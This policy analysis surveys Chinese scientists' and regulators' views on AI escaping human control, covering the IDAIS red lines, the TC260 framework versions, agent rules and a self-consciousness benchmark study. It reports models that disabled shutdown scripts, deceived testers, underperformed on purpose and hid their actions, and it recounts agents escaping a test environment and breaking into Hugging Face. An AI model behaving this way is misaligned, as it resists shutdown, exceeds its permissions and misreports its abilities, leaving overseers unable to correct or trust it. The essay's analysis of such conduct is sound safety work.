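Nothing with mass can reach the speed of light because the energy needed to accelerate it grows without limit. A comparable claim about intelligence needs a similar explanation. The forum comment does not report one, but there are three obvious candidates.

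One view is that the human brain is already about as intelligent as any physical system can be. This is hard to believe, because the brain has to fit through a birth canal, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals along nerves at around 100 metres a second at best. Huang Tiejun rejected the idea in 2015. According to Logogram, he found no fundamental barrier to matching or surpassing the brain, either by building something physically like it or by simulating it. He expected machines to have better components, work without rest, cooperate in any numbers and improve themselves repeatedly. This was a forecast, and Huang thought the answer would be clear by 2025, but he did describe how machines could surpass the brain.

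Another possible reason is that the brain does something that no computer can do. The academic may have had this in mind, having reportedly spoken of the intelligence of Turing machines, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised model of what a computer can calculate. A few philosophers and physicists have argued that people can grasp truths that no computation can reach. If they are right, machines will always lack that ability. But a machine without such mathematical insight could still surpass every human at other tasks, such as military planning.

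The last candidate, that a system that learns from people cannot surpass them, is the most plausible of the three for language models, because they learn mainly from human writing. But systems can also learn in other ways. An essay in Scientific American describes how AlphaZero, a Google program, learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Within nine hours of starting, it played better than the best people and the best rival programs.

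AlphaZero's result disproves the claims that machines can never beat people at a demanding intellectual task and that they can only copy human skill, but it does not show that a machine can surpass people in general. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate a game perfectly with little computing power. A program learning to run a country cannot play millions of practice rounds and see who won. Huang's examples from 2023 have the same limitation. He pointed out that AI's sensors were more precise than human sense organs and that large language models had more general knowledge than any individual, but better senses and a better memory do not amount to better judgement.

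A takeover would be possible even if AI could never exceed human intelligence. People have taken over countries without being more intelligent than everyone they defeated. Huang has said that AI runs thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a machine no more intelligent than a good engineer would do about a year's thinking in nine hours, and its owner could run many copies at once.

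### Testing language models for self-consciousness

The argument from self-awareness is useful as a guide to safety only if someone can tell how close a machine is to self-awareness. In *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024), Chen, Yu and colleagues from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tongji University and Fudan University tried to find out by testing ten leading models for what they called self-consciousness.

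They took their definition from a 2017 article by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues, who divide conscious processing into global availability and self-monitoring. Information is globally available when a system can use it for many purposes at once, as a driver who sees a red light can brake, remember the light and tell a passenger about it. Self-monitoring is a system's ability to assess its own thinking, as when someone estimates their chance of success before starting a task. The definition concerns what a system can do with information and leaves open whether the system feels anything.

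Chen and colleagues divided these two abilities into ten concepts. Under global availability they put situational awareness, sequential planning, belief and intention. Under self-monitoring they put self-reflection, self-improvement, deception, harm, knowing what one knows and knowing what one does not know. They defined each one mathematically with a structural causal game, a diagram that links the decisions of several agents to chance events and to what each agent wants. This allowed them to define mental terms by behaviour. A model counts as aware of its situation, for example, if it makes the decision it would have made had someone told it that situation outright:

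*D*(actual) = *D*(told its situation)

A model that would do the same thing in every situation also meets the definition as written. The definition needs to require that the fact in question make a difference to the decision, as Chen and colleagues' definition of belief does.

The researchers adapted existing sets of questions for the tests, some of which are only distantly related to the concepts they stand for. The questions about intention come from a benchmark on whether models understand what online shoppers intend to buy, which is not the same as having an intention. All ten models did well on them. The test of whether a model knows what it does not know matches its concept more closely. One question gives the weight of paper that some friends recycled and asks how long it took them. The correct response is to admit not knowing, since the question contains no information about time.

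Random guessing would have scored 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 76.5% overall, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 72.6% and its o1-preview 72.4%. Scores differed much more on single concepts, ranging from 23.4% to 83.3% on knowing what one does not know. Models did worse than guessing on knowing what they know, which required correct and consistent answers to the same statement in up to ten wordings. The team concluded that the models were in the "early stages" of developing self-consciousness.

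The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal activity of four models whether an answer was right or wrong. For most concepts, the difference was clearest in the middle layers of the network. They then tried to strengthen these patterns in three models by altering the activity directly, but this rarely improved the answers, and strong interventions often made them much worse. Extra training on belief and sequential planning worked better, raising the accuracy of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, on both.

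These results provide little evidence about the threshold. An overall score of 76.5% does not mean that a model is three quarters of the way to having a self, and the study does not give a score at which a model would become dangerous. It also cannot detect conscious experience, which its definition excludes. If a classifier can tell right answers about belief from wrong ones, the model represents something about the question, but it could do that with no concept of itself. Situational awareness is the concept most relevant to losing control because, as Chen and colleagues explain, a model that understands that it is being tested might hide what it can do.

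The models they tested are now two years old, and researchers have since asked more directly whether models can observe their own states. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites the Shanghai study. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger test, though not a Chinese one. The researchers inserted known patterns into models' internal activity and checked whether the models' reports about themselves changed accordingly. Asking a model about its thoughts is not enough, because its training data includes many human descriptions of thinking and it can produce a convincing but invented answer.

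The researchers found at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, though they were unsure how far the result applies outside such experiments. The most capable models they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, which suggests that the ability may grow as models improve in other ways. If so, a kind of self-awareness may emerge gradually, and developers who waited for an unmistakable sign of it before taking precautions would probably act too late.

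### The wording of the official frameworks

Self-awareness also appears in Chinese policy. According to NDTV, the September 2024 framework lists it among the steps by which a future AI might come to compete with people for control. This wording is closer than that of most Western policy documents to the view that only a self-aware machine could take over, but it does not commit the regulators to that view. NDTV's summary does not make self-awareness a condition of the other steps. If the steps are in chronological order, the AI obtains resources and copies itself before it becomes self-aware.

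The September 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources, replicated itself and sought power. NDTV's summary of that version does not mention self-awareness, but the drafters may not have removed the word from the full text.

By September 2026, TC260 was describing reported behaviour as well as a hypothetical future. In its section on the risks of models, it warns that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. The model may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. An accompanying box cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to carry on with a task, much like the agent in the hospital example. Other models recognised that they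 were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done.

TC260 attributes all of this to the model trying to complete its task, rather than to self-awareness. This is essentially Omohundro's argument. In a passage on cyberattacks, the committee goes further and warns that an agent with a legitimate task may spontaneously form an *intention* to attack and then carry it out, though it does not suggest that the agent has a mind.

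It is unclear from these passages whether TC260 still regards self-awareness as a step towards a contest for control. The committee treats escape from human control separately, as one of the "derivative" risks that AI poses to society. But it does say that the reported behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control a model, interrupt it or trust the tests. Engineers can check whether a model stops when told to without settling whether it has a self.

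## The scientists who warn that AI could escape human control

Six prominent Chinese experts have signed statements warning that AI could escape human control. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun hold senior posts in universities or state-backed institutes. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu before founding Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), and Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of BAAI. The warnings in these statements do not depend on whether a machine has a self. All six experts want international agreement on the danger, but they differ on when it will arrive, how much to spend on it and whether to slow AI development.

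### What each of them fears

Yao gives the most technical reason for concern. In July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he told the news service Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than expected and lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports that he also mentioned other experts' fear that AI smarter than people would be difficult to control. Yao's remedy is safety governance, and he thinks that if governments do it well, people everywhere can have a better life.

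Yao won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, a field where a guarantee means a proof. Computer scientists can prove that a route-finding algorithm returns the shortest route on every possible map, but nobody can prove anything comparable about a large language model, so developers rely on tests. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous, its true rate of dangerous behaviour is probably below 3 in 10,000. An agent given a million tasks a day could still act dangerously almost 300 times a day. This limit holds only if the agent behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

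Zeng is more concerned with the goals of a very capable system. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. Without such a reason, a superintelligence could be dangerous even if it were not hostile to people. He also asked the Council to consider setting up a working group on AI.

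He and Xue later spoke at an event on existential risk that the American senator Bernie Sanders chaired, before the incidents of July 2026. Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, reports that they and two Western speakers considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome rather than distant science fiction, and called for stronger international cooperation. The institute attributes these views to all four together, so it is hard to tell which arguments were Xue's. But the call for cooperation fits his career, which has been largely in governance.

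Huang worries about speed. In 2024 he forecast that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster, and wondered what would be left for people. According to Logogram, he distinguishes sudden risks from gradual ones. The first atomic bomb alarmed people at once, while pollution from chemical fertilisers builds up slowly and is hard to measure. Loss of control could be sudden and obvious, as when an agent escapes, or so gradual that people might not notice they could no longer overrule the systems running their banks.

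Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, but in a mid-2025 interview he argued for speeding up defences rather than slowing development, which he compared to building stronger shields instead of blunting a spear because it is too sharp. He also claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had launched several other major models in the meantime. Huang's comparison suits criminals who attack with AI better than it suits loss of control, where the people building the defences would be slower than the AI they were defending against.

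Zhang Ya-Qin has talked mostly about funding for AI safety. In October 2023 he urged governments and AI companies to spend far more on making frontier AI safe. The following month he asked for 10% of capital to go to safety, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). His clearest position on the danger itself comes from a joint statement he helped organize in October 2023, whose signatories saw a serious risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether".

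Zhang Hongjiang signed the same statement, which called for procedures to shut down any system that crosses agreed limits. That year BAAI, which he then chaired, devoted a full day of its annual conference to the risks of AGI. Sixth Tone describes this as a first. His signature is weaker evidence of his views than a speech would be, because people sign joint texts without agreeing with every sentence.

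### How soon, and how much to spend

Huang has predicted since 2015 that AGI will arrive around 2045, while Yao said in 2025 that it was coming faster than expected. The joint statements are compatible with both views. The signatories wrote of an existential risk "in the coming decades" in October 2023 and "within our lifetimes" in March 2024.

The disagreement affects what people should do first. If AGI is 20 years away, there is time to train researchers and negotiate treaties, and Huang can reasonably hope that defences will keep up. If it is only a few years away, governments would have to use the tests and rules they already have.

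Spending proposals also vary. Under the October 2023 statement's proposal, leading developers would commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, and governments would fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement, and a month later he asked companies for 10% of their capital. That is less than a third of the research budget of any company that spends more than 30% of its capital on research. AI developers spend heavily on research, so Zhang was probably asking them for less than he had already endorsed.

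At about the same time, the investor Lee Kai-Fu, who had just founded an AI start-up, proposed that a fifth of researchers work on safety. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, but doubts that this is realistic. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory also wants safety and capability to advance together.

None of the six has shown why a third is the right share, so the figure is better understood as a call to make safety a major part of the work. Safety was not a major part at the time. In January 2024 Fu Jie, one of the few people in China then studying how to interpret the internal workings of advanced models, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not get enough funding.

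### From extinction to red lines

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode counted more than 370 signatories at the launch, three of them Chinese: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhan Xianyuan, a researcher at Tsinghua. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

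Signing the statement did not commit anyone to a pause, a budget or a law. Signatories did not have to believe that AI could escape human control, since someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen could also sign. But Singer and colleagues think that the signatures of senior Chinese figures on this and similar documents helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth.

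Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao Qiqi, who was at a law and politics university in Shanghai, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). *Science* published it in May 2024. They warn that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and call on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Co-authors are responsible for a paper's argument, so this is better evidence of what Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao believe than signing a one-sentence statement.

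In the same month as the preprint, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with Stuart Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The four conveners signed a joint statement, as did Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang. CHAI, the research centre Russell founded, published the text in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

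Signatories supported several duties for governments and developers:

- Governments should register the creation, sale and use of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies.
- They should monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.
- Independent auditors should check frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models.
- If a system crosses a red line, a limit that AI must never pass, its operators should immediately shut down every copy.

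The last demand would be very hard to meet for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify it, and no government can find and switch off all the copies on thousands of private computers. A state that took the rule seriously would therefore have to act before the model is released.

The Ditchley signatories did not specify the red lines. Their successors did so in Beijing in March 2024, at the only one of these meetings whose statement all six signed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five rules. An AI system must not:

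- have the ability to copy itself, or to make itself more capable, unless people expressly agree and take part;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
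- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Most of these rules concern what a system *can* do. A model that is able to copy itself without help breaks the rules even if it never does so. This is stricter than a ban on copying, but also easier to enforce, because engineers can test for the ability in a laboratory before anything goes wrong. The rule on power instead forbids an action, and only when the gain in power is undue, so somebody would have to decide how much power is too much for an AI system that manages a factory or trades shares.

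The other four rules depend on the rule on deception, because if a model can reliably fool its testers, passing their tests is only weak evidence that it follows the other rules. The deception rule may also be the hardest to check, since a model that is good enough at deceiving would pass that test too.

The signatories said developers should have to show convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. For the reason Yao gave, no one can produce such proofs for today's large models, so developers could not release frontier models if regulators insisted on proofs. If regulators accepted ordinary tests, they would face the same problem as with the agent that passed 10,000 of them. The signatories did not say how much evidence would be enough.

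They also wanted governments to register large training runs, and repeated the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their AI regulations good enough. Supporting red lines in general was no great political risk for a Chinese scientist. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang had spoken at Davos two months earlier about red lines that AI must not cross. Accepting an international audit of Chinese law was a much bigger step, because the leadership puts so much weight on sovereign control over AI. The signatories included Fu Ying, the former vice minister of foreign affairs.

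The day after the discussions, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI's founder took part in the dialogues, so this is not an independent account, and enthusiasm in a meeting may not lead to changes to the rules.

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was mainly about enforcement. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the signatories said developers must show their own governments that their systems will not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. They also wanted an international body that could eventually set standards for verifying that countries were enforcing these rules.

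### The Shanghai statement

At a dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists said that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This claim is stronger than the one from Ditchley Park because it is about current systems and includes propensity, a tendency to do these things as well as the ability.

The signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations, testing by people hired to make a model misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted red lines that other countries could verify, an international body to coordinate the checks, and research into systems that are safe by design rather than patched later. Jin describes the result as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but the scientists at Ditchley Park had asked for "sufficient human control" nearly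 two years earlier.

The table shows which of the six signed each text. The names for the dialogues come from FAR.AI's page and from the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Text | Yao | Zhang Ya-Qin | Zeng | Xue | Huang | Zhang Hongjiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 (at launch) | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
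| *Managing extreme AI risks*, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Lists differ | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |

Zhang Ya-Qin attended the Venice meeting, and FAR.AI counts him as a signatory, but he is not on the other list. A missing name may only mean that the person did not attend. The absence of Zeng's name from the Shanghai text is not evidence that he had doubts about it, and he kept warning about uncontrollable AI.

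### A ban on superintelligence

All these proposals would let developers continue if they met certain conditions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The conservative advocacy group Turning Point USA reported more than 29,000 signatures soon after publication. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both signed the Beijing red lines with Yao.

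Signatories to the statement support a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it, though summaries often omit the second condition. Unlike the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the statement sets no end date or technical threshold. It also doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. Developers could continue training anything short of superintelligence during the ban.

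A scientist can support the Beijing red lines without supporting this ban. The red lines would block one route to superintelligence, in which a system improves itself without human approval and help. They would still allow a developer to build a superintelligence with people involved at every step, if the developer could show that the system would stay within the other limits.

Huang's views are the hardest to reconcile with a ban. He rejects blunting the spear, and he has described the "core mission" of AGI as guarding and expanding human civilisation. He envisions AI helping people overcome climate change and the limits of the body, and spreading into space while people watch over the Earth. Yao's position is compatible with a ban but does not require one, since he expects a good future if safety governance works. Zeng's warning to the Security Council gives more support to a ban. If it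 may take decades to find a reason for a superintelligence to protect people, building one sooner would be reckless, and a ban might have to last for decades.

### The London declaration and the July break-ins

In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a fifth joint statement, at the Royal Society in London. This one put the misuse of AI first. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the main warning, that within a year groups with little technical skill will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. AI-assisted biological attacks would follow more slowly. Loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems appears near the end, among broader future risks.

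Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin: preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") calls on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delay before release. The signatories ask for a legal compact because they do not think voluntary promises are enough. They consider delays especially important for frontier open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse. They also say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

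Three months later, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The London signatories had been right about how capable the models were at hacking, but they had treated cyberattacks mainly as something malicious people would do with AI, and loss of control as a later problem. The July incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. The delay they proposed before release would protect the public from a model's customers, but not from a model that escapes while its developer is testing it, so the tests themselves need secure containment.

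It is less clear whether the agents crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. They carried out a cyberattack without being told to attack that target, but the rule applies to attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Because the rule is about ability, a strict reader could argue that any system able to break into a major company already violates it, while a lenient reader would wait to see how much damage the attack caused. If governments adopted the rule as written, they would probably have this argument after every incident.

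In Beijing in 2024, the scientists wanted to forbid AI from improving itself without human approval and help. Officials have since moved closer to the scientists' description of the danger. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned of AI takeover, quotes TC260's judgement that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make the next ones more capable.

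### Professors who do not train the models

One objection is that most of these people do not run frontier training. A professor can demand a third of a company's research budget without losing anything, but the company's managers would have to take the money from other work, probably the work that keeps them level with their competitors. Of the 13 Chinese signatories in Beijing, only two worked for companies that develop frontier models: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The only one in Venice was Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and the only one in Shanghai was Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun. The lists for the first four dialogues include nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

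This is a good reason to doubt that developers will do what the signatories ask, but it does not make the warning less likely to be true. Academics may underestimate how well engineers can control their systems, but they have less to gain than companies do from playing down the danger, or from exaggerating it to advertise how powerful their models are.

The scientists' defenders can argue that in China a professor may have more influence than a chief executive. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas, often as advisers to party leaders. Xue advises the State Council. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying are leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leaders have credibly claimed government support. Singer and colleagues also think a 2025 speech by Xi may show the group's influence on the leadership. Two officials from CAICT, the industry ministry's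 think tank, signed the Shanghai statement, including the head of CAICT's AI institute. If regulators adopted the scientists' proposed rules, developers would have to follow them whether or not their executives had signed any statement.

The reply is more convincing that the scientists have access to the government than that the government follows their advice. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions, and that its immediate priority was AI-driven growth.

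Leading an institute should give a scientist more direct power, since its head can move money and staff. BAAI has built large language models, so Huang is closer to the work than most of the other professors. He has called for investing as much in addressing AI's risks as in developing it. Yet according to Logogram, BAAI has not been a major producer of research on AI safety and security.

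## The view that the risk is real but governable

Chinese regulators and many of their advisers accept that AI could escape human control, but they expect technical standards, testing and state oversight to contain the danger while companies keep building. CNA describes this as the general view among Chinese policymakers. On 15 September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He also said that Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security, and he proposed a global framework with the United Nations in the main role.

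### The case for governing while building

Much of the case rests on the idea that people can make a technology safer as they use it, which Liang Zheng illustrates by comparing AI with cars. Many of AI's failures so far look like ordinary mistakes that engineers know how to fix, such as a leaky test environment or an agent with more permissions than its job needed.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the approach "dynamic balance". He explained it in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, which the Chinese-language site 华侨网 reposted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Regulators tighten the requirements when they find a higher risk and relax them when the risk is lower, rather than looking for one fixed point between safety and innovation. Wen doubts that this holds innovation back, because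 an unsafe innovation may destroy more than it contributes.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, makes a similar argument in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance"). The government wants a "development flywheel", in which innovation leads to applications, which lead to more innovation. CAICT's researchers think the industry can keep growing only if the flywheel has a "safety core".

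The Chinese state also has unusual power over its companies. It already makes them file their models before launch, and in 2023 companies held back chatbots for months while officials finished the rules.

But dynamic balance works only if people notice a risk in time to tighten the rules. CAICT's researchers acknowledge that defences for AI are still at an exploratory stage, that AI is harder to test than conventional software networks, and that traditional management methods fit it poorly. They are confident that people can govern the risk but do not claim that anyone has done so yet.

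### The AI-45° Law

The best-known Chinese statement of this view is *Towards AI-45° Law*, a December 2024 position paper by Zhou Bowen and colleagues from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua. They complain that researchers have produced safety proposals and warnings of extreme risk, but no comprehensive guide to balancing safety with capability. Their simple rule is that the two should advance together.

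The name comes from a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A developer on the graph's 45-degree line adds as much safety as capability. Below the line, capability exceeds safety, and Zhou and colleagues call the result "Crippled AI". Far above it, a developer has a very safe system that can't do much.

The rule is about results rather than spending, so it is stricter than the scientists' request for a third of research budgets. A developer could spend half its money on safety and still fall below the line if the research went badly. Taken literally, the rule would then require the developer to pause capability work until safety caught up, which is more than most people who hold this view would accept.

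But nobody could enforce that pause, because the axes have no agreed units. Benchmarks measure capability imperfectly, and safety has no comparable scale. The angle of any line depends on the scale, so stretching the vertical axis can move a developer from below the line to above it without the developer changing anything it does.

Even with agreed units, staying on the line might not keep people safe. Suppose an agent's capability is measured by how many tasks it completes in a day, and its safety by how rarely it does something dangerous. The old version completes 1,000 tasks a day and acts dangerously once in 10,000 tasks. The new version completes 10,000 tasks a day and acts dangerously once in 100,000. Capability and safety have both grown tenfold, so the developer is on the line, but both versions act dangerously once every ten days. If the old version managed calendars and the new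 one manages bank transfers, each dangerous act can now do far more damage. Staying on the line also doesn't establish how much safety is enough, so red lines would still be necessary.

Zhou and colleagues also classify safety research using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from noticing patterns, through predicting what an action would change, to working out what would have happened otherwise. They define five levels of trustworthiness for AGI: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The levels give researchers an order in which to work, but they are not units of measurement, and nobody can say how much trustworthy reasoning makes up for a given gain in capability.

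### Three versions of the official framework

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. Its introduction describes the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched the year before. The committee has issued a new version every September since.

It released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), the CAC, China's internet regulator, guided the work, and the drafters included two specialist cyberspace bodies, research institutes and companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning on AI risk"), a Korean analysis, counts 26 participating organisations. Companies that help write the rules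 can keep them practical but also lenient.

TC260 sorts the dangers into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. A model that invents facts is an example, and so is one that deceives its testers.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI badly or a system fails in use, as when a robot injures someone or an agent launches a cyberattack.
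- **Derivative risks** are effects on society, culture, ethics and the environment. TC260 puts the possible escape of AI from human control here.

In practice, loss of control falls under all three classes. An agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company would belong in the first class as a misbehaving model, the second as an attacker and the third as an escaped system.

The table shows how the versions changed. The middle column follows Wen's account.

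| Version | Main subject | What it added on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Inherent and application risks | A future AI might compete with people for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | Derivative risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics | A possible sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 (2026) | Agents and robots | Reported cases of models evading control, a warning about self-accelerating AI, and a plan for norms on catastrophic risk |

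Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the 2025 revision a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He said on the CAC's website that the aim was no longer only to prevent risks but to keep the technology under human control (China Daily, 2025). He thought the framework should protect, among other things, the long-term survival of humanity. An expert commentary on the same website, quoted by CNA, referred to AI "breaking loose".

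In the 2026 preface, TC260 notes AI's self-accelerating trend and says the technology's speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee and control. It recommends "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) there, a much weaker response than the Beijing signatories' ban on self-improvement without human approval.

TC260 also wants people to "actively research" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is notable in an official document, but such norms do not exist yet, and a promise to study them is not binding. The same paragraph gives equal weight to development and safety and then makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), so an official who had to choose between development and safety could cite it in support of either.

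Among the inherent risks of computing equipment, TC260 lists some countries' use of technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software, tools and services. A chip embargo does not make a model more likely to deceive anyone, so the entry makes sense only if *anquan* includes independence from foreign suppliers. The United States could not agree to reduce every risk in the framework without giving up its chip policy. OhmyNews concludes that China and the United States negotiate with different definitions of the threat.

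The framework is guidance and is not legally binding, but Wen told CCTV that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, and that following it earns customers' trust. Few Chinese companies would want to justify ignoring it to the CAC, which helped produce it.

### Rules for agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. They named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to CNA, and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, intervening, and recovering afterwards. They also said users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

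CNA calls these instructions "rules", but *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* ("Risk prevention and compliance for AI agents under the new agent rules, part 1"), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, classifies the text as a policy document. It argues that companies' legal risk comes mostly from existing law. Its example is a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but has such wide permissions that it starts issuing refunds. A court or regulator could hold the agent's owner responsible for failing to set sensible limits.

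Framework 3.0 includes an appendix on managing agents, whose approach OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its job requires. A person approves high-risk operations. When the owner retires an agent, they cancel its credentials and end any processes still running.

These measures would help with the hospital agent that had a reason to edit a shutdown script. It would have access to the patient records but not to the script or the idle servers, and it would need someone's approval to get more access. But permissions are software too, so they only stop an agent that respects them or can't break them, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems in July.

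China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If adopted, it would make part of this guidance binding. Its effect will depend largely on whether it covers the agents that developers run inside their own laboratories or only those they sell.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

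Britain set up a new state institute in 2023 to test AI systems. China's counterpart is a coalition of existing institutions, and Singer and colleagues traced how it formed.

Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi were prominent in building the association. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, several Chinese groups competed for the same role, but none won outright. During this period, websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. The association includes universities such as Tsinghua, state-backed laboratories such as BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and research bodies under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is at the centre, and the association's address and telephone number are there.

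One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for development against the safety specialists.

Besides representing China abroad, the association can advise the government and give its experts a better platform. It does not impose requirements on companies. In mid-2025 it left testing to members such as CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear. This arrangement suits a leadership that has not decided which institution to trust, but it leaves no single body with both the duty to examine a dangerous model and the power to stop it.

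Even so, China's association took up catastrophic risk, which had been the original concern of the British and American institutes. By contrast, France and India did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their institutes in early 2025.

### Xi's statements and the talks with Washington

Xi's statements have moved in the same direction. In the October 2023 initiative, he called for AI that was safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, according to CAICT's December 2024 risk report. "Controllable" could have meant independent of foreigners, but his statement in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must remain under human control is harder to read that way.

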